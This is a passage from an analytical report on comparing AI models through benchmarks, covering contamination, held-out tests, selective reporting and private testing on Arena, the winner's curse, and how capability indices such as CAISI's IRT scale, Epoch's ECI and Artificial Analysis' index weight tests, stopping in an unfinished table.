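Faulty tasks could explain part of the difference. If the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers rejected were impossible, the highest score a model could get on SWE-bench Verified without memorized fixes would be about 84%. GPT-5.5 would then have solved 97% of the valid tasks and DeepSeek 88%, a gap of 1.4 log-odds, almost the same as on PortBench. But Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both scored above 84%, so either some of the rejected tasks are solvable or these models had memorized fixes. If the highest score without memorized fixes were 90%, the gap would be only 0.7 log-odds. Faulty tasks also can't explain why Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 switch order, because lowering the maximum score would not change which of them scored higher.

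PortBench's scoring adds more uncertainty. CAISI counts the share of hidden test cases that a rewritten program passes, so a score of 44% could mean that 44% of the programs pass every case and the rest pass none, or that every program passes 44% of its cases. Log-odds describe the chance of completing a task, so with partial credit the figure of 1.5 is approximate and could be too high or too low. SWE-bench Verified may be scored in a similar way, since CAISI described that score as a share of test cases in July, although it had said a share of tasks in May.

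The best-supported explanation is that the tests require different skills. SWE-bench Verified involves repairing an existing project, while PortBench involves writing a whole program in another language, which GPT-5.5 seems unusually good at. Faulty tasks probably also narrow the gap on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination may contribute, but these scores do not show that it does. Newly written repair tasks would help settle the question. If DeepSeek's log-odds fell much further than GPT-5.5's on them, memorising or narrow practice would become the more likely explanation.

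### The coding claim for GLM-5.2

Z.ai described the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8". CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than even Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.6 scored about 60%.

CAISI found that Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 12 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, and by 19 on PortBench, a held-out one, but in log-odds the lead was 0.8 on both. These figures don't support the conclusion that GLM-5.2 had learned the public tests. Z.ai and CAISI therefore disagree because they used different tests or settings, and contamination of SWE-bench Verified isn't needed to explain their disagreement.

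### Whether outsiders can trust a held-out test

Keeping PortBench private protects it from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking whether its tasks are valid or favour certain models. As of May, CAISI had published only a one-sentence description of the benchmark and promised a fuller one. Balunovic and colleagues make the same objection to private mathematics tests, and add that the tests' creators can give access to some companies and not others. *Beyond Benchmarks* recommends that evaluators have no stake in the results, but the US government has one when it compares American models with Chinese ones.

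CAISI downloaded the Chinese open-weight models and ran them on its own servers, but it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. If testing ever leaked PortBench tasks to a developer, the developer would therefore more likely be American. Such a leak could not have helped a model the first time CAISI used the tasks, but it could help later models.

CAISI can answer part of the objection. It fixed its tests in advance, so it cannot have picked PortBench because DeepSeek did badly on it. It also reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on GPQA Diamond, and later the scores Z.ai reported on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. CAISI's servers are therefore unlikely to have made the Chinese models perform worse, although these results do not check the software CAISI used for coding tasks.

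Results from other organisations are better evidence of a US lead. A private foundation runs ARC-AGI-2, and on its semi-private set GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek was also 1.5 log-odds. MathArena, whose researchers work in Zurich and Sofia and publish nearly all their results, found that GPT-5.5 was the strongest model overall and DeepSeek V4 Pro the strongest open one. These results make it hard to dismiss the US lead as a product of CAISI's methods, but they do not confirm how large the lead is in coding.

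Zhang and colleagues kept their new problems private but promised to publish them by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. CAISI could likewise publish PortBench tasks once it had finished using them, so that other researchers could look for errors and repeat the comparison.

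## How selective reporting changes a gap

Selective reporting means publishing only the tests, settings or model versions that make a model look best. It can make the gap between two models too large or too small, or put the wrong model ahead, even when every published score is accurate and no model has seen the test questions. This can happen on Arena, where developers may try out many versions of a model before release, and in the score tables that developers publish with new models.

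### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers use Arena before releasing a model. The researchers combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Arena's public data leave out models still in private testing, so the researchers also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which developer had made them.

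"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 64 private models. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard and Amazon had seven, while academic laboratories had none. Developers saw each version's rating and did not have to publish it.

These counts are approximate because a model's answer about its maker can be wrong. For example, some systems that Arena itself was testing answered that they were ChatGPT. The three months also included Meta's preparations for a launch, so other companies may test just as heavily before their own launches. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the paper acknowledges this.

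Developers also receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in about 34% of the sampled comparisons, although those days' samples contained only 100 to 152.

To test whether training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

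| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 200 rating points, while general knowledge stayed level or fell slightly. A model can therefore become much better at Arena-style prompts without becoming more knowledgeable. The data help partly because prompts recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January. A frontier model would probably gain less, since its developer already has plenty of conversations to train on.

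### What picking the best version adds to a rating

A developer who picks the top-rated version of a model tends to pick one that was lucky in its votes as well as one that voters like. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average, from luck alone. A rival that tests only one version doesn't get this advantage. For comparison, 22 points separated the top four developers on Arena in March 2026.

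The expected bonus is the standard error multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of versions. The factor is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. For closely matched models, the standard error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires to list a model, and about 6 points after 3,000.

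| Equally good versions tested | Bonus at 1,000 votes each | Bonus at 3,000 votes each | Bonus at 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

This bonus shrinks as the chosen version receives new votes. If luck has raised a model's score by 22 points when it enters the leaderboard with 1,000 votes, and Arena then collects another 9,000, only about 2 of those points remain.

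Real differences between versions remain as votes accumulate. In an example by Singh and colleagues, the versions' true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 27 such versions and 3,000 votes each, the top one would score about 42 points above the average version. About 38 of those points would be a real advantage with Arena's voters, and 4 would be luck. A rival whose models were just as good on average, but who submitted only one, would typically appear about 42 points behind.

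### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much a model's rank can depend on which version is tested. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had optimised for conversation, reached second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The open-weight version that anyone could download ranked 32nd when The Decoder (2025) reported the standings on 12 April.

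Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not say that the result excluded the model people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site.

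Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, in remarks Willison also quoted. He said the released version had no such tuning. His account suggests that deliberate tuning was the main cause of the high rank and that lucky votes added little, if anything.

The 30-place gap between the two versions does not show how many rating points the tuning added. The Decoder noted that score differences on the leaderboard were often marginal, and in 2026 Qwen3.8-Max fell 17 places by losing only 16 points. Still, people who took second place as evidence that open-weight models had almost caught up with closed ones were relying on the score of a model that nobody could download.

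### How Arena's operators replied

The Decoder reported that the site's operators, who then called it LMArena, defended private testing as a legitimate way to find the version people prefer. The operators answered the study point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

The operators' strongest objection is to the size of the bonus. The study originally claimed, based on a simulation, that private testing could add about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, argues that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions, and that the result depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. The operators' own simulation, with 50 identical versions and 3,000 votes, gave a bonus of about 11 points.

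The two sides' estimates of the effect of luck alone are close. For 50 versions and 3,000 votes, the exact calculation gives 14 points, and the formula in Singh and colleagues' appendix gives an upper limit of 18. In their revised paper, they estimate the total effect of testing 20 differing versions at about 50 points, although one summary box still gives 100 points for ten. The 100-point figure is not a reliable estimate of what happens on Arena.

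The operators add that part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model. That is a good defence of the rating itself, because a version that voters really prefer deserves a higher one, but a weaker defence of the gap between two developers when one has tried 27 versions and the other has tried one. The training experiment is another reason for caution, because a gain with Arena's voters may not carry over to other work. The operators reply that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the size of that gain on the real leaderboard is still unknown.

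Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on Arena, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The operators correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, since the difference is about 17 ± 30 points. But a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting this kind of chance variation, so the experiment supports the study's argument about small gaps.

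Arena's operators also disputed the study's figure for open models, saying that these models made up 40.9% of Arena's data, not 8.8%. Most of the difference comes from definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the study's 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.5%.

Large companies did test far more private versions, which the operators attribute to larger laboratories developing more models. They deny giving anyone preferential access. They say that their testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that they helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

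### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, later introduced a public list of retired models. In it, LMArena also promised to share every vote behind the public leaderboard from July 2025.

Later rules address the Maverick problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, requires developers who offer a model early on Arena to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. A privately tested model's score stays marked as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

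*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's more recent policy, still lets developers test several private versions, limited only by Arena's capacity, and withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Arena sends the private results only to the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish all these results and set a public limit, such as three versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal.

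New models with few votes therefore still need the most care. In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255 votes and a standard error of about 5 points. If Google had picked it as the highest scorer of ten equally good versions based on those votes, luck would account for about 8 points of its 20-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon, with nearly 29,000 votes, led Opus 5.5 by 13 points, and the same selection would explain about 3 of them. After this correction, Google would still lead Anthropic, but Carbon's lead over Argon would shrink from 7 points to about 2.

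### Luck at the top of ordinary benchmarks

The top score on a long list tends to be too high even when every developer submits one model and publishes the result. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models on each sample, and comparing the top model's score on that sample with its score on the full benchmark.

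Xu and colleagues' snapshot of SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. They estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 percentage points of that score. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. In the random samples, each of the two leaders came first only about 30% of the time, and the researchers placed 13 models in a leading group whose order they could not determine from the data.

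Across 14 benchmarks, the researchers' correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. They tested the method by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. Keeping questions private does not prevent this error, because it comes from the limited number of tasks.

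The problem is worse when developers don't disclose how many versions they tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many versions a developer could have tried before its published lead stopped being statistically significant. A lead of about 1.6 standard errors passes the usual 5% test for a model being better than its rival if the developer tried only one version, but a cautious reader should require about 2.9 standard errors if it tried 27.

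The cautious threshold can be too strict because versions of one model tend to fail the same questions, so picking the best one raises the score less than it would with unrelated versions. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related versions had the same effect as five to 19 unrelated ones. A lead of 2.6 standard errors could survive 13 to 17 hidden versions, depending on how alike they were, and a lead of 3.0 on another list survived all 27.

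Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models. Only three passed even the ordinary test for chance, which makes no allowance for hidden versions. It therefore makes sense to check whether chance could explain a small lead before considering hidden versions.

### How the choice of tests and rivals changes a table

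A developer can be more selective in its own results table than on a leaderboard, because it decides which tests and rival models appear in the table. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the tests DeepSeek chose, but it was only about level with an eight-month-old model on the set of tests CAISI had fixed in advance.

Selective reporting can change a gap even when the reported scores are accurate. CAISI reproduced the one DeepSeek score it checked, but V4 Pro did worse on some tests that DeepSeek's report did not include, such as the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and the programming tasks in PortBench. Leaving these three out of CAISI's own results changes who leads.

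| Tests in the average | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 72.1% | 76.9% | Opus 4.6 by 4.8 points |
| Without the three | 87.8% | 87.2% | V4 Pro by 0.7 points |

A test can be missing from a developer's report for reasons other than hiding a bad result. DeepSeek, for instance, could not have run PortBench, because CAISI keeps it private.

The choice of rivals has a similar effect. On CAISI's combined index, V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5, 199 behind Opus 4.6 and 51 ahead of GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI compared V4 Pro's costs with GPT-5.4 mini's because it wanted a US model of similar ability and price. A capability table with the same choice of rival would make V4 Pro look like a leader. The same questions about tests and rivals apply to Moonshot's table for Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026.

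### Effort, attempts and scaffolds

Two models can also take the same test under different conditions. In October 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 to its search leaderboard at medium effort and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Any gap between their scores reflects the settings as well as the models. Arena now includes the effort setting, and sometimes the scaffold, in many models' names, so readers can at least see the mismatch.

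Extra attempts can create a gap between equally good models. Suppose two models each solve every task 40% of the time. If one gets a single attempt per task and the other gets four, with any success counting, their scores will be 40% and 87%. In practice the difference is smaller, because a model that fails a hard task once will often fail it again.

Scaffolds caused a dispute over OpenAI's o1 model. Alejandro Cuadron ran o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported (Reiter, 2025). Reiter concluded that OpenAI had changed the set-up in a way that was perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

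In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The two tests covered different sets of problems, and the released model was not the version from December. OpenAI may also have used a stronger scaffold and more computing power. A reader who relied on the December figure would have overestimated the released model's score by about 15 percentage points.

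Even a short instruction can change a gap. CAISI got 5–10% lower mathematics scores from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 when it left out the developer's prompt. The prompt contains no mathematical help and only asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. GLM-5.2 was 0.9 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the competition test SMT 2025 with the prompt, and would have been roughly 6 to 11 points behind without it.

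GPT-5.5's mathematics scores match those in CAISI's evaluation two months earlier, so CAISI probably did not retest it with Z.ai's prompt. That would be reasonable if the aim is to show each model at its best. GPT-5.5 also scored so close to 100% already that a new prompt could have raised its scores only slightly.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding "under similar token consumption", meaning that the models processed similar amounts of text. Such a comparison shows what users get for a given amount of computation, but it can understate the gap if the stronger model improves more when it has longer to work. Results at the highest effort are better evidence of which model is most capable, while a company with a fixed budget may prefer Z.ai's comparison.

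### How far developers' scores exceed independent ones

SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) estimated the combined effect of these choices by comparing developers' own scores with independent results for the same model and benchmark. Across 194 pairs, the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55).

US and Chinese developers did not differ significantly (p = 0.29; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 29% of the time). This is evidence against the idea that only Chinese companies publish flattering scores, though a sample of this size could still miss a moderate difference in reliability.

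A developer may know better than an outside tester how to get good results from its model, so part of the average 5-point difference could fairly reflect what the model can do. Other parts could come from extra attempts or a favourable scaffold. The comparison covers only 15 of the 291 benchmarks that SPAR Research tracks, and independent testers tend to choose well-known models and tests. Subtracting 5 points from every developer's score would therefore overcorrect some and undercorrect others.

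The main danger in measuring a gap is comparing one model's score from its developer with another model's independent score. If developers' scores are 5 points too high, this adds about 5 points to the first model's lead, whereas comparing two developers' scores leaves the gap unchanged. On six of CAISI's nine tests, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 points or less, so an error of this size could remove or double many of the gaps that people argue about. SPAR Research's estimate of the US lead over China ranged from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the measure.

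### Checks for any published table

A reader can test most published comparisons in a few minutes:

1. **Find out who ran each test.** Compare developers' scores only with developers' scores, and independent ones with independent ones. Footnotes often show that a rival's figures came from somewhere else.
2. **Match the model names exactly.** Words such as "experimental" or "preview" may mean that the public gets a different version. On Arena, also look for a preliminary mark and a low vote count.
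3. **Compare the conditions.** Look for differences in effort, tools, prompt, scaffold and number of attempts. If the table does not state them, treat a lead of 5 points or so as unproven.
4. **Look for missing tests.** The developer's previous table and its rivals' tables show which tests it could have included. Then remove the test on which the new model does best and see whether it still leads.
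5. **Look for missing rivals.** An independent ranking from the same month will show whether the strongest competitor is in the table.
6. **Ask how many versions the developer tried.** If it does not say, a lead of less than about three standard errors could come from picking the best of a few dozen.
7. **Search for an independent rerun.** One matching score suggests that the developer's set-up works as described, but it says nothing about the tests the developer left out.

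## How many tests are combined into one capability scale

A developer that chooses its own tests can often find several that make its model look good. A capability index makes this harder by combining results on a fixed set of tests, which the developer didn't choose, into one number per model. Combining tests also helps because the best models soon score near the maximum on any single test, and because each test favours models that are good at its kind of work. But the gap between two models still depends on the tests, weights and formula that the index's makers choose. Three widely cited indices each use a different formula.

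### A weighted average: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, uses the simplest formula. It scores each model on nine tests, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The table shows the weights in version 5, which the company introduced in October 2026.

| Category | Tests and weights |
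|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, tasks across business software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real software projects (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, computer tasks (10%) |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks (15%); CritPt v2, hard physics problems (10%) |
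| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge (10% for correct answers, 5% for not making up answers); HLE-Diamond, expert questions (10%) |

A lead of 20 percentage points on FrontierCode adds 3 points to a model's lead on the index, while the same lead on GDP.pdf adds 1. Saturated tests shrink the total gap because they count toward the total without separating the models. If two models differ by 20 points on two-thirds of the index and tie on the rest, their totals differ by about 13. Artificial Analysis removed the science test GPQA Diamond in September 2026 for this reason.

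AA-Briefcase produces a rating instead of a percentage, so the company converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points becomes 5 percentage points on that test and 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled both figures, and the test results don't show which divisor is right.

### Ability minus difficulty: CAISI's index

CAISI works with individual tasks instead of average scores. It uses the simplest form of item response theory (IRT), a method from school testing that estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

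1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer estimates both abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, so a task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty. In May, CAISI fitted its index to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones.

The odds of success under this formula are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, so the formula implies that the ratio depends only on the difference in ability and is the same for every task. CAISI stated in July that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds, so a difference of d points multiplies them by 10^(d/400). The 460-point difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore corresponds to an odds ratio of 10^(460/400),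 or about 14.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Ratio of the odds | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (1260) over DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) | 460 ± 40 | 14 | 11 to 18 |
| GPT-5.5 over Claude Opus 4.6 (999) | 261 ± 39 | 4.5 | 3.6 to 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over DeepSeek V4 Pro | 199 ± 39 | 3.1 | 2.5 to 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro over GPT-5.4 mini (749) | 51 ± 54 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

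The intervals are based on the assumption that the errors in the two models' scores are independent. Odds 14 times as high do not mean 14 times as many solved tasks.

When every model attempts every task, this formula ranks the models in the same order as a weighted average of their results would. But it spaces them differently and, unlike an average, can compare models that attempted different tasks.

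### Linking tests through shared models: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's data is much patchier, because it collects results from many sources and years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The paper uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

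Models that took several tests provide the links. Suppose an old model took only test X, a new model took only test Y, and a third model took both. The third model's two scores show how much harder Y is than X, which makes it possible to place the old and new models on one scale. The formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the level at which a model scores 50%. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise with capability. It is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, and low when their difficulty varies widely.

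The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Many solutions would fit equally well, since adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

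On the original scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The formula predicts that GPT-4 would score 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 would score 93%. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, it predicts 31% and 79%. The same difference in capability multiplies the odds by about 3 on the first test and 8 on the second. An ECI gap, unlike a CAISI gap, therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed ratio of odds.

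Ho and colleagues also compared their results with a measure outside the index, the time people need for the tasks a model can complete. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known times and used it to predict the rest. The combined capability score explained 85% of the variation in these times (on a logarithmic scale), while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. A few benchmarks did better, but each had results for at most 13 of the models. This is good evidence that combining tests captures something most single tests measure less well.

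The method also has weaknesses. Because it uses a benchmark's average score, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. Some scores come from developers, who may have picked the best ones, so Epoch AI also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models may be more heavily tuned to benchmarks, in which case ECI understates the gap between open and closed models.

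### How tests, weights and missing results change the gap

CAISI gives equal weight to five domains and, within each domain, to each benchmark, so a benchmark that is alone in its domain counts for more. The table shows how this weighting changes plain averages of the nine scores CAISI published in May. The figures are percentages, not index points.

| Weighting | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
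|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine benchmarks equally | 86.6 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| Each of five domains equally | 83.1 | 70.7 | 63.1 |
| Mathematics and science only, half each | 92.9 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

Weighting by domain increases Opus 4.6's lead over DeepSeek from about 5 points to nearly 8, because hacking and abstract puzzles, where DeepSeek is weakest, then count for 20% each instead of 11%. Counting only mathematics and science puts DeepSeek slightly ahead. None of these weightings is correct for every purpose, because each reflects a view about which abilities matter.

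The choice of tests can have an even larger effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 on the tests DeepSeek chose, but 199 points below it on CAISI's index. That difference is seven times the ±28 margin CAISI gives for DeepSeek's score. The margin covers chance variation within the chosen tests, but not uncertainty about which tests to choose.

CAISI imputed DeepSeek's score on the hacking benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond, estimating it from only some of the challenges. Once IRT has estimated a model's ability and the tasks' difficulty, the formula gives the model's chance of success even on tasks it never attempted. The estimate is accurate if the model would do about as well on the untested challenges as the formula predicts, but it can't reveal an unusual strength or weakness there. The benchmark makes up a fifth of the domain average above, so an error of 5 percentage points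 in the imputed score would change that average by 1 point.

GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems, so the May table has no abstract reasoning result for it. IRT does not count a missing result as a failure, though a carelessly computed average might. But if the model is worse at abstract puzzles than at other tasks, its score of 749 is too high. The missing result may also partly explain why its interval is ±46, compared with about ±28 for the other three models.

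### Whether one number is enough

Under CAISI's formula, a model with higher ability should have better odds on every task. Results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 contradict this. In July, GPT-5.5 led by 22 ± 8 percentage points on the hacking challenges, while Opus 4.8 led by 6 ± 5 points on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Chance is unlikely to explain either lead.

The formula can also fail when neither model is clearly ahead. CAISI's three mathematics tests have 143 problems in total, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed about five of them. Opus 4.6's overall lead implies that its odds of solving a problem are 3.1 times as high. By that formula Opus should have missed about two problems, but it missed about nine.

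Ho and colleagues found similar patterns among developers. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

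A single number still predicts a lot. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explained 81% of the variation on average. But their data include both weak and strong models, which differ mostly in general capability. The best few models are close in general capability, so their specialities can decide which one comes first. A single index is therefore more reliable for identifying the leading group than for ranking the models within it.

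Separate scores for each domain show differences that a combined score can hide. CAISI fitted a second scale for cybersecurity. On that scale, GLM-5.2 matched a more recent US model than it did on the overall one. Epoch AI publishes versions of ECI for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Raschka (2026) calculates a profile for each model from Artificial Analysis' categories. Mistral Large 4, for example, scores 26 overall, but 41 in knowledge work and 13 in science.

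### Why points from different versions cannot be compared

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) scored Moonshot's new model at 57 on the Intelligence Index. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model's successor at 46 to 47. The successor is the better model, but the index had changed between the two reports.

| Version of the index | Introduced | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
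|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 57 | – | – |
| 4.3.2 | September 2026 | 44 | 55 | 53 |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | – | 46 | 57 |

On version 4.3.2, K3.1 Pro scores 11 points better than K3, but it looks 11 points worse if you compare its version 5 score with K3's July score. The version 4.3.2 scores come from the company's pages *Kimi K3 (Max) vs. Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning)* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and from a Korean news report by 송 (2026) on K3.1 Pro's cost and speed.

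Replacing one test accounts for more than half of K3's fall from 57 to 44. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. K3 scored 85.0% on the old test and 12.6% on the new one, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*. Because the test has a weight of 10%, this drop lowered K3's index score by 7.2 points. K3.1 Pro scored 67.2% on the new test, and the gap between the two models on that test accounts for about half of K3.1 Pro's 11-point index lead.

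On 24 October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the index. Three days later, after version 5 had lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9 points and raised Astra's by 4, K3.1 Pro was 11 points behind, although neither model had changed. In the same update, the top model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

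Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that 60% of version 5 comes from tests with private questions or answers, up from 40% in early September. This change would lower Kimi's score if Kimi had benefited from practice on public tests. But the update also added new kinds of tasks, including research and writing software changes that a project's maintainers would accept. The totals do not show whether Kimi lost points because the tests were private or because they required different skills.

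Earlier updates had similar effects. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 60, Kimi K2.6 at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. In June, on version 4.1, Artificial Analysis scored them 55, 43 and 44. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek grew from 8 points to 11, and the two Chinese models switched places. The highest score on the index fell from 63 in August, when Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 5 first, to 58 after the October update, so a chart joining scores from different versions would make the best AI models appear to get worse.

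The other indices also change. Epoch AI refits its whole index when new results arrive, which can slightly change a model's score even if its own results are the same. CAISI used 16 benchmarks for its overall index in May and 15 in July. Scores are safest to compare when they come from the same version of an index on the same date. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which is meant to track models over time on one continuous scale.

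### What the indices show about the current leader

When version 5 came out in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had 57 and 55, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. The number of tasks gives a rough margin of error, and several heavily weighted tests have only 40 to 132 tasks. For a model that solves about half of the tasks on each test, the standard error of the total is about 1.7 points, so the 95% interval is about ±3.4. The margin for the difference between two models is at most about 5 points, and probably less because they take the same tasks. Anthropic's 1-point lead over OpenAI was therefore a practical tie, while its 8-point lead over Google was too large to be luck.

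*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, 7 points above Opus 5.5, but took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $26.54 per task. In December, EconoTimes still wrote that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. That was true in October, but K3.1 Pro was 18 or 19 points behind Fable 5.2. The article also mentioned K3.1 Pro's fourth place overall, which it had held on version 4.3.2. It started no higher than seventh on version 5.

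The table shows these results alongside the CAISI index and the Arena text ratings. The margins for Artificial Analysis are the rough upper limit calculated above.

| Measure | Leader | Compared with | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
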